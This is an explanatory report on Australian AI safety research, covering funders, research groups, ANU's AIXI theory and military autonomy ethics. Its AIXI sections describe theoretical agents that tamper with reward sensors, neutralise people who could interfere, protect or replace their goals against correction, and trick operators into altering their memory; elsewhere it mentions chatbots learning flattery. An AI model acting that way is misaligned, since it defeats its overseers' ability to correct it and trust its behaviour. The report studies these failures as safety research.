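# Australian university research on AI safety, alignment and normative AI

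## What counts as AI safety research, and who does it in Australia

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Researchers in Australia have worked on it since the mid-2000s, when theorists at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra began to study mathematically how a machine with very general abilities would behave. Computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and military ethicists at other universities have since taken up parts of the subject, as have engineers at CSIRO, the national science agency. They seldom use the same term for the work, which different departments call safety, ethics or responsible AI.

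### The systems

Most current research concerns foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The most familiar are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent and widely informed, but developers have to train it further to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests.

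Much of that later work uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some outcomes of its actions more than others. A program learning a video game tries moves more or less at random, receives points for some of them, and comes to favour those moves. For a language model, the "move" is an answer, and the reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The system learns whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the designer intended. For example, a chatbot rewarded for answers that people like can learn to flatter them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general error goal misspecification, meaning that the stated objective is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one.

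An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Developers usually make one by connecting a foundation model to tools such as a web browser or a file system. An agent may also hand parts of a job to other agents. Unlike a chatbot, whose wrong answers do harm only if somebody acts on them, an agent acts on its own mistakes. Older theory uses "agent" more broadly for anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, including game-playing programs.

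### Four classes of research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. It aims to prevent systems from competently pursuing the wrong goal. One problem in the field is corrigibility, which is whether a system will cooperate when its designers find a mistake and try to correct it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists corrigibility among the problems ANU was then studying. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve that goal. The goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it.

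Catastrophic-risk research asks how AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or societal collapse, and how to prevent it. In 2025, Tim Dubber and Seth Lazar argued that there is a credible danger of AI agents built by armed forces for cyberattack bringing down critical infrastructure around the world. Their paper came from the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab (MINT Lab), which Lazar founded at ANU. Catastrophic-risk research is wider than alignment because an obedient system in the wrong hands might cause such a disaster, as might a misaligned one.

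Responsible AI engineering turns ethical and safety principles into practices for designing, testing and monitoring AI systems. An engineer in this field might ask what a company must record while an AI agent runs so that someone can later work out why it went wrong. The field tries to prevent failures that occur because a system's builders lacked the checks to catch its faults. In *AI is transforming the world*, CSIRO calls responsible AI both an ethical duty and a competitive advantage for Australian industry.

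AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, accountability and justice in the use of AI. A system can do exactly what its owner intends and still wrong people. For example, an institution may treat people unjustly when it bases decisions on predictions about them. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, another paper from the MINT Lab, Lazar and Jake Stone examine whether the injustice lies in the prediction or in what the institution does with it.

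This report classifies projects by the failure they try to prevent, regardless of how they describe themselves. Normative AI research is the philosophical study of what AI systems, and those who build or govern them, ought to do. It is a method that can be applied to different kinds of failure, so this report does not treat it as a fifth class. The MINT Lab, for example, has used it to study both cyber-weapons and predictive justice.

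The labels "AI safety" and "alignment" are a poor guide to what counts as research in the field because their meanings vary. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. A study of biased hiring software would therefore have counted as AI safety research under the 2025 edition but not under the 2026 one. Definitions of alignment differ too. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as the activity of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and warn that their glossary applies only to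 their own document.

Sorting by failure also follows a real difference in how researchers think. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. However, they assigned papers to camps by keywords, so the figure reflects vocabulary as much as substance. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent had used terms from both keyword lists.

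### A hard case: testing a chatbot's moral reasoning

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted at ANU and Queensland University of Technology, tested how well language models identify the morally relevant facts in a story. In the first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 moral cases from earlier publications. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, judging, among other things, who had better identified the relevant features and who had weighed them better. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of five measures. For the second experiment, the team wrote 12 new stories that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts in these stories. The team concluded that the published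 cases had let the models skip the hardest part of the task, which is separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

A second study, by much the same team, had more encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 1,000 cases and then added noise: an unrelated anecdote, irrelevant details or an old chat history. A model that attends to the right things should list the same moral features before and after. The team could therefore compare each model's two answers with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, without human judges or another model to mark them. Across eight models, the number of features often changed, but the similarity of their content stayed above the threshold the team had set. This is evidence that the models are consistent, but a model that overlooked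 the same fact both times would also score well. The team relies on earlier comparisons with people for the accuracy of the first answer.

The tests count as alignment research because both papers put great weight on AI systems that act. The 2025 paper gives two reasons for the work: people may turn to AI for moral advice, and autonomous systems will have to notice moral considerations and restrain themselves accordingly. If poor advice were the only concern, the tests would belong to AI ethics. But the failure both papers address is an agent that carries out its task efficiently and misses the one fact that should have stopped it.

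The tests do not fit perfectly under the definition of alignment used here. Alignment in this sense means doing what designers or users intend, and a morally sensitive agent would sometimes decline to do so. The MINT Lab's research outline avoids this conflict by defining alignment as "normative competence in action", where normative competence is the ability to recognise and act on the reasons that bear on one's conduct. Yet one of the outline's eight projects asks whether alignment damages moral reasoning, a question that makes sense only if alignment and normative competence can differ. The tests fit more easily under Bengio and colleagues' broader definition, which mentions values and norms.

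There is also a dispute about what such tests measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accounts of human moral judgement usually include emotion, bodily experience and social learning as well as inference. Current models have no "moral competence" on a strict reading of the term. A sceptic could then treat the tests as checks on how reliably a model handles cluttered text, which would put the tests closer to responsible AI engineering.

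### Employers and funders

Universities employ most of Australia's AI safety researchers, usually in ordinary departments of philosophy, computing, mathematics or psychology. The AI institute at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) has dozens of affiliated groups, which UNSW lists in *Affiliate groups*, on subjects from solar cells to harmful algae, and the only one with "safety" in its name is a centre for infrastructure engineering. A few of the groups do work relevant to the safety or ethics of AI, including Toby Walsh's Algorithmic Decision Theory group and the Trusted Autonomy Group at the university's Canberra campus.

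The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the main public funder of university research outside medicine. *National Competitive Grants Program* divides the ARC's existing schemes into two families. Discovery grants support fundamental research, and include Discovery Projects, which pay for a particular piece of work, and fellowships, which pay mainly for a person: the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award, the mid-career Future Fellowship and the senior Laureate Fellowship. Linkage grants support work with business, government or community partners. The largest of these are the Centres of Excellence, which bring several universities and outside partners together on one theme for years. One, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), studies the social effects of automated decisions.

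Most grants are modest. In the 2026 round, the ARC awarded more than $370 million to over 520 Discovery Projects, according to The Waite's *ARC Discovery and Linkage Projects success*, an average of roughly $700,000 each. That is enough to employ one or two junior researchers for a few years. The schemes differ by career stage and type of partnership, but none is reserved for AI safety, so alignment researchers compete with applicants from every other field.

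Lazar's career shows how a group can grow under this system. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* records an early-career award from 2013, when most of Lazar's publications were on the ethics of war, and a Future Fellowship from 2022, the year the MINT Lab opened. Lazar's research has also had supporters outside the ARC, including Google, OpenAI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Johns Hopkins University's profile *Seth Lazar*.

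After a review it published in July 2026, the ARC will replace 15 grant schemes with seven. According to the ARC's *Revitalised NCGP*, the first new scheme, Explore, should open in March 2027 to fund high-risk exploratory research, and the last will take full applications in 2029. Future Campus reports in *ARC Grant Reforms Finally Unveiled* that mid-career and senior fellowships will end. Explore may suit speculative alignment work, but the kind of fellowship Lazar held while building the lab will no longer exist.

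CSIRO, a federal agency with its own scientists, is mostly outside this competition. Its data and digital research arm, Data61, does most of the agency's work on responsible AI. In *International AI safety report 2026*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources names Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, as Australia's representative on the report's expert advisory panel. The panel gave technical feedback, and none of the report's credited writers lists an Australian institution.

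Research also takes place in cooperative research centres, where universities, companies and government agencies pool money and staff for a fixed period to work on a problem they have chosen. Defence cooperative research centres do the same with military partners. One of them, Trusted Autonomous Systems, was founded in 2017 and brought ethicists and lawyers into the design of military machines. The federal government also has its own testing unit, Australia's AI Safety Institute.

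### The groups and where they are

Researchers in this field move often, so their listed affiliations can be misleading. The MINT Lab dates its move to Johns Hopkins University to January 2025, but Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the ANU professorship as running to 2026 and the Johns Hopkins post as starting that year. The 2026 study of moral sensitivity still lists ANU as the only address for three of its five authors.

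| Group or line of work | Where and when it began | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of general agents | ANU, 2006 | Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had joined DeepMind in London by 2019 |
| Ethics and trust in military systems | UNSW Canberra and partners, mid-2010s | UNSW Canberra has a Trusted Autonomy Group |
| Reinforcement learning with several objectives | Federation and Deakin universities, Victoria; safety work from 2018 | Same universities |
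| Responsible AI engineering | Data61, 2019 | Data61 |
| MINT Lab | ANU, April 2022, after a university project that began in 2018 | Johns Hopkins University, Washington, from 2026, with some staff at ANU |
| ADM+S | RMIT University, Melbourne, 2020 | RMIT, with branches at other universities including UNSW |
| Surveys of public trust in AI | University of Queensland, 2020 | University of Melbourne |
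| Mathematics of neural network training | University of Melbourne, 2021 | Partly at Timaeus, a non-profit outside the university |
| Philosophy of AI catastrophe and shutdown | Australian Catholic University and ANU, 2022 | Dispersed; Simon Goldstein is at the University of Hong Kong |
| Cataloguing of AI risks | University of Queensland, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2024 | Same universities |

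## Theory of general agents at ANU, 2006 to 2019

Marcus Hutter came to ANU in 2006 with a mathematical theory of the most capable agent possible. He had published a first version in 2000 and developed it at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. For its first decade it was mainly a theory of intelligence, but around 2016 Hutter and a group of students began using it to study how such an agent might escape its designers' control. Their papers are some of the earliest university research on AI alignment.

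### AIXI

In decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which requires knowing how likely each result of each action is. An agent in an unknown environment lacks those probabilities. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter addressed this problem with a prediction method from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives simpler programs more weight. By the time of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter was calling this agent AIXI.

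AIXI lives through a fixed number of cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The program $q$ is one guess about how the environment works, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, output exactly the observations $o_1$ to $o_m$ and the rewards $r_1$ to $r_m$. Each has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit of length halves the weight.

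The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle, $k$, to the last one, $m$. The other sums average this total over everything the agent might observe. Each "max" reflects the assumption that the agent will choose its best action in that cycle, and "arg max" picks out the action, $a_k$, that leads to the highest average. AIXI learns because programs that contradict its experience drop out of the last sum.

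No computer can carry out this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify the programs that never finish. A machine could approach AIXI's choice through better and better approximations, but it could not in general know when it had reached the answer. Hutter called this limitation the theory's major drawback from the start. Simplified versions can run, and Hutter describes one, built by Joel Veness and others, that learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

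Hutter and Shane Legg, a former student from his years in Switzerland, also defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI scores highest by this measure. In their 2018 review of the field, Everitt and colleagues argue that the definition matters for safety because, if two agents of very different intelligence have incompatible goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

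### Seizing the reward

AIXI maximises a reward signal that somebody has set up to stand for success. Taking control of that signal is known as wireheading. In 2012 Hutter thought AIXI would probably not do this, because an agent that drugged itself with reward would soon die and so collect little reward in the long run. He also cited recent work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on agents that delude themselves.

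Four years later Hutter's view had changed. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report 1. The earlier argument about early death fails if the agent can also protect itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that first neutralises anyone who could interfere and then gives itself maximal reward for the rest of its life. *AIXIjs* (2017), a web demonstration of AIXI-like agents by John Aslanides and others, includes a small world in which wireheading yields more reward than following the rules.

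One way to avoid this is to define the agent's goal over states of the world, such as positions on the board, so that it gains nothing from false sensor readings. The designer must then specify exactly which states are good, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of rewards. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn the true utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every state of the world, and it treats each reward as evidence about that function.

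This is not enough on its own, as an example from the paper shows. A chess agent can bring about a neutral position or lose the game. It is considering two utility functions:

| Utility function | Probability | Value of neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | +1 |

Given these beliefs, the expected value of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (+1) = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent should avoid losing. But suppose it can lose on purpose and also rig its sensor to report +1. Only the second utility function assigns +1 to a lost game, so an agent that treats the report as true becomes certain that losing is good. It can foresee this, so it values the plan at 1 × (+1) = 1. The agent prefers the plan to the neutral position because it can choose evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy.

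The cure is a restriction on which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways to predict its next reward. It can ask what its sensor will show, or it can ask what the reward should be, given its beliefs about the utility function. An action is permissible only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. Losing with a rigged sensor fails the test: the sensor will show +1 with certainty, whereas the agent's beliefs about utility give +1 a probability of only 1/3. For actions that pass, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action $a$ reduces to

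$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Here $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, $C(u)$ is the agent's present probability for the utility function $u$, and $u(s)$ is the value of the state under that function. The formula no longer contains the reward signal, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting it, and the designer does not have to list forbidden ways of corrupting it in advance.

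They also tested the idea in a toy world of 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor was accurate in only one of those conditions. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose the condition in which the sensor reported the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the restriction left the new agent with only accurate-sensor states to choose from.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working correctly, and the paper leaves open how to guarantee this in a realistic system. Some tampering passes the test by coincidence. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 gives the right answer in the neutral position. The agent could therefore still wirehead by accident, even though the theorem shows that it has no incentive to do so.

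### When an agent would change its goal

An agent that can edit its own code can take another shortcut by replacing its goal with an easier one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They examine whether the program would use the command. The paper grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of a series of local meetings supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

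Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals. Bill Hibbard proved a version of this claim in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The ANU group found that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates its plans.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command, because every later moment will then score 1. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, the highest score possible. After that the agent has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case its only goal is to survive so that it can keep scoring 1, and it may be hard to stop.

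An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that changing its code will not change how it chooses actions. It is indifferent to whether it types the command, so it might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a modified self would act differently. It foresees that a self satisfied with any result would play worse, so it does not type the command. The group proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself.

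However, a realistic agent would not be corrigible, since it would protect a badly specified goal as firmly as a well-specified one. Ignorance of possible changes to its software can make an agent easier to correct. As Everitt and colleagues explain in the 2018 review, Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, values actions as if the agent will always act optimally later. It leaves out the possibility that someone will change the software, so the agent has no reason to prevent the change.

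The theorems assume that an agent knows exactly what each modification would do. They also cover only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the program that runs the board and have it report wins, so wireheading would need a separate solution.

### What "death" means in the theory

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to all its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a one in ten chance of receiving no further observation, and without one it cannot act again.

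The paper proves that a reward-maximiser treats death in this sense exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will therefore avoid certain death, because no outcome is worse. If all its rewards are negative, death is the best outcome and the agent will seek it. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves an agent's choices unchanged in standard reinforcement learning, but in this formalism it can make an agent that would have avoided death seek it.

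AIXI does not know its environment, and the longer it survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. In the dangerous world it has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps. If it does survive them, the probability it assigns to the dangerous world falls from 50 to about 11 per cent. This happens even if the world really is dangerous, because the agent would have to die to get evidence against the safe world, and it cannot update its beliefs after death. The agent does not gain this confidence about risks it avoids, so if it has never jumped off a cliff, it can still believe that the jump would kill it.

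Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was intelligent enough to work out how, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They call the proposal tentative and point out that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. The proposal also relies on death having a default value of 0. If the designer includes an explicit death state in the agent's model, the effect depends on the reward the designer chooses for that state.

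### The 2018 literature review

In their 2018 survey of the new field, Everitt and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They give two reasons to study AGI safety before AGI exists. One is precaution, as when a city makes its buildings earthquake-proof even though an earthquake is unlikely. The other is scientific interest in how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

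The review compares the problems that nine research agendas set out to solve. Value specification means giving an AGI the right goal, and reliability means making sure it keeps that goal. Other shared problems are corrigibility, security against attackers, avoiding fatal mistakes during learning, and making decisions that people can understand. The comparison includes ANU, MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and centres at Oxford and Berkeley. ANU's entry lists corrigibility, corrupted rewards and data, self-modification and decision theory. ANU had not published an agenda, so the review inferred one from the group's recent papers.

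Some of the less familiar problems concern AIXI's foundations. Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, had argued that AIXI's way of weighting programs might be dangerous in itself, because some of the programs would contain simulated agents that might have reasons to manipulate anyone who relied on the predictions. The review calls the argument intricate and does not say whether it would matter for a practical system.

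The review also reports a more practical result from a 2017 paper by Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and others, which found that an agent has much less incentive to corrupt its rewards if it can check them against several sources. The review found little government policy to survey, and observes that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist.

### Unambitious and pessimistic agents

Hutter's next safety papers, written with Michael Cohen, proposed designs for agents that would be safe even if they were extremely capable. Cohen and colleagues set out to build an agent with no reason to seek power. In their design, the agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends, and the agent receives 0 for any remaining steps. The agent tries to maximise reward only for the current episode, and it cannot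 affect the outside world until the door opens. By then its rewards are fixed, so power outside the room is useless to it.

To learn, the agent sometimes lets a human mentor act for a whole episode, and it does this more often when it expects to gain more information. The paper proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its need for the mentor gradually disappears.

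The difficulty is that the agent might come to believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and then trick the operator into having someone alter that memory after the episode. A world model in which this works could fit all the agent's experience so far. The paper therefore penalises models according to how much memory they use to simulate events during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

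The safety proof depends on this last claim, which is an assumption. The paper supports it with data on game-playing programs, whose memory use grew with the size of their environments. The theorem also shows only that, with a strong enough penalty, the agent will probably be unambitious from some episode onwards, and it does not identify that episode. Like AIXI, the agent would need impossible amounts of computing power. Since the operator rewards answers that seem right, the agent has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is correct. The design reappeared in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

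In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent to avoid disasters that nobody has thought to describe. The agent keeps its most likely models of the world until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It lets a mentor act instead if every plan has a worst case of zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

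For any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, the agent's models include one that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No experience can count against this model while the event has not happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the model stays on its list, and any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The proof puts the probability of this at no less than

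$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of belief that the agent takes into account, $w(\mu)$ is its initial probability for the true model of the world, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by $w(\mu)$. Take, for illustration, values of 0.01 for $w(\mu)$ and 0.1 for $c_E$. A 99 per cent guarantee then requires $\beta$ to be 0.99999, far more pessimism than the 95 per cent in the earlier example. Starting the agent off with a long period of mentor-led actions would raise its probability for the true model and make the requirement less severe.

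The guarantee assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. The agent is also only as safe as its mentor, because the guarantee doesn't cover events the mentor has already caused. Since the agent has no definition of "bad", it also avoids unprecedented events that would be good. It can still outperform the mentor. If the mentor chooses by tossing a coin and heads gives more reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

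### Idealised agents and neural networks

Nobody can build AIXI, and the most capable systems today are neural networks. Developers may train a network by reinforcement learning, but they do not program it to calculate expected reward. We cannot determine from a theorem about a perfect reward-maximiser whether the trained network will pursue reward, something that happened to accompany reward in training, or no consistent goal.

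The ANU researchers concede part of this. Martin and colleagues warn that the agents people build may behave differently from the ones in their proofs. The 2018 review adds that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and is separate from its environment, whereas a robot is part of the world it acts on. The review also reports the American engineer Eric Drexler's view that highly capable AI need not be an agent, and that a collection of specialised tools might do the same work more safely.

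Cohen and colleagues defend their method by arguing that "future AI" is too vague to analyse rigorously, so researchers need a precise algorithm to study, even one that cannot run. Everitt and colleagues argue in the self-modification paper that perfect rationality is the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. The review's reply to Drexler is that people will be tempted to turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Developers have since turned language models into agents.

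The appeal to a limit is the weaker defence, because it leaves open how close a real system must come before the theorems apply. The results are more useful as statements of conditions. An agent has a motive to seize its reward if it plans to maximise the signal it receives and can foresee that tampering will raise it. The theory alone cannot show whether a particular network meets those conditions, but researchers can test for them.

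### Where the researchers went

Legg is the best known of Hutter's students but did not study at ANU. Legg completed a doctorate under Hutter in Switzerland in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in London two years later. Jan Leike completed a doctorate under Hutter at ANU in 2016. By 2017 Leike was at DeepMind and was first author of its collection of AI safety problems. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024.

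Leike and Legg also co-wrote a 2017 paper with Christiano and others on learning from human preferences. People compared pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and the system inferred a reward function from their choices. Developers later adapted this technique to train chatbots. It draws little on the AIXI formula, but it addresses the difficulty of writing down a goal, which the ANU group had studied in theory.

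Tom Everitt, who was still at ANU when the 2018 review appeared, went to DeepMind too. So did Elliot Catt, another of Hutter's doctoral students. Cohen had worked with Hutter as a master's student at ANU, but was at Oxford by the time the papers on unambitious and pessimistic agents came out. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and an ARC Discovery Project supported the paper on pessimistic agents.

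Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019 and kept an honorary professorship at ANU, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. In 2024 he published a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with Catt and David Quarel. That year he also returned to the subject of safety in "ASI Safety via AIXI", a keynote on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at the Australian AI Safety Forum.

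## Ethics and trust in military autonomous systems, 2015 to 2026

While Hutter's group at ANU studied a theoretical agent, other Australian researchers turned to machines that armed forces were already developing. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, unlike a remotely piloted drone, whose crew decides when to fire. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW in Sydney, campaigned for an international ban on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defence instead funded a research centre to develop military machines that people could trust.

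### The argument over a ban

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Walsh helped launch an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. They worried mainly about proliferation, because autonomous weapons require mostly software and cheap hardware, not the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons. They expected that if one major power built autonomous weapons, others would follow, until the weapons reached the black market. Dictators and terrorists could then use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. The signatories accepted that machines could spare soldiers' lives, but thought this would also make governments more willing to fight.

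Two more letters followed in 2017. In August, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged the United Nations to act, and in November more than 100 Australian AI researchers asked the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to support a ban. In 2018 Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. The boycott ended within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control.

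Other researchers preferred to build safeguards into the weapons. In 2018 Jason Scholz, a defence scientist, and Jai Galliott, a military ethicist at UNSW Canberra, argued for "minimally-just" AI. A weapon with this AI only has to recognise what it must never attack, such as a building marked with a red cross, and divert the strike. Working out which attacks are justified would be much harder. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flight MH17, the airliner that a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. A missile with this safeguard would have turned away from a passenger aircraft. If such safeguards work, a ban that covered them could lead to civilian deaths.

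These arguments largely address different questions. Scholz and Galliott compare a strike with the safeguard to the same strike without it, whereas the signatories worried about who would eventually own the weapons. A safeguard in an Australian missile offers no protection against a copy whose owner has removed the safeguard. But a ban restrains only the states that comply, and inspectors cannot easily tell from the outside whether a person or a program chooses a drone's targets.

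### The Trusted Autonomous Systems centre

The government announced the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre in July 2017, and the company that ran it started in mid-2018, according to *Current Initiatives & Opportunities* by Scholz (2021), by then the company's chief executive. The centre's funding came from a federal defence technology fund, the Queensland government and the armed forces directly. The federal fund committed $50 million over seven years, Australian Defence Magazine reported.

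A fact sheet from Trusted Autonomous Systems lists eleven universities as participants, including Queensland, Griffith, RMIT, Flinders and UNSW. Companies usually led the projects. By the centre's account in Defence Connect, there were 23 of them. Thales worked on teams of underwater and surface vessels that clear mines, Austal on automating a retired patrol boat, and BAE Systems on software for running several uncrewed ground vehicles at once.

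The centre also paid for work that no single company would own, including an online guide to the regulations for uncrewed vehicles and a toolkit for identifying the legal and ethical risks of military AI. According to Advance Queensland, the guide includes a tool that translates the rules for avoiding collisions at sea for autonomous vessels.

### The Method for Ethical AI in Defence

The centre's main contribution to ethics began with a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, which it ran with the air force and Defence's science agency. The 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including universities, arms companies and the Red Cross. The resulting report's lead author was Kate Devitt (now Kate Conroy), a philosopher at the centre. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report in February 2021 to support policy development, but it is not an official position.

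Only 56 of the 104 participants used the online platform to propose hypotheses about what ought to be allowed, attach evidence and vote. They produced 84 hypotheses, 227 pieces of evidence and 964 votes. A hypothesis went forward only if it had more than 80 per cent agreement, more than 11 contributors and a high enough evidence score. Devitt and colleagues combined the successful hypotheses with existing ethics frameworks and advice from Defence to produce 20 topics, grouped into five "facets".

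| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the system does? | Training for those who use it; the commander's role |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Evidence that it works; fit with operators and other systems; transparency; human psychology; how much autonomy to allow; confidence; recovery from faults |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety; testing; misuse; secure suppliers; dependence on foreign technology; software that guides decisions to use force; people whose data it uses |
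| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | Recognising surrender and protected symbols; calming a conflict |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability; explanations of its decisions |

The scoring favoured points that most participants already agreed on. Evidence against a hypothesis cancelled evidence for it, so a contested claim, such as the claim that nobody should build autonomous weapons, would probably have dropped out. Devitt also owned the platform, an interest disclosed in the report.

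Some topics, such as "confidence", raise technical problems. One is whether a system can detect when an input falls outside its training. An image classifier trained to recognise tanks, trucks and ambulances divides its probability among those three categories. Given an image of a tractor, it may report "truck" with high confidence because it has no category for other objects. Devitt and colleagues therefore want to measure both how likely the label is to be right and whether the object belongs to any category the system was trained on.

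The Method has three practical tools. The first is a checklist that developers use to describe the military setting, their ethical framework, the decisions the AI will support and how it works with its operators. Developers must also bring in suitable experts and test the system. The second is a risk matrix that lists each ethical issue with a risk rating, actions, a deadline and a named person. The third is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which the contractor also writes for projects with higher ethical risk. Defence can use this plan when it reviews whether a weapon is lawful.

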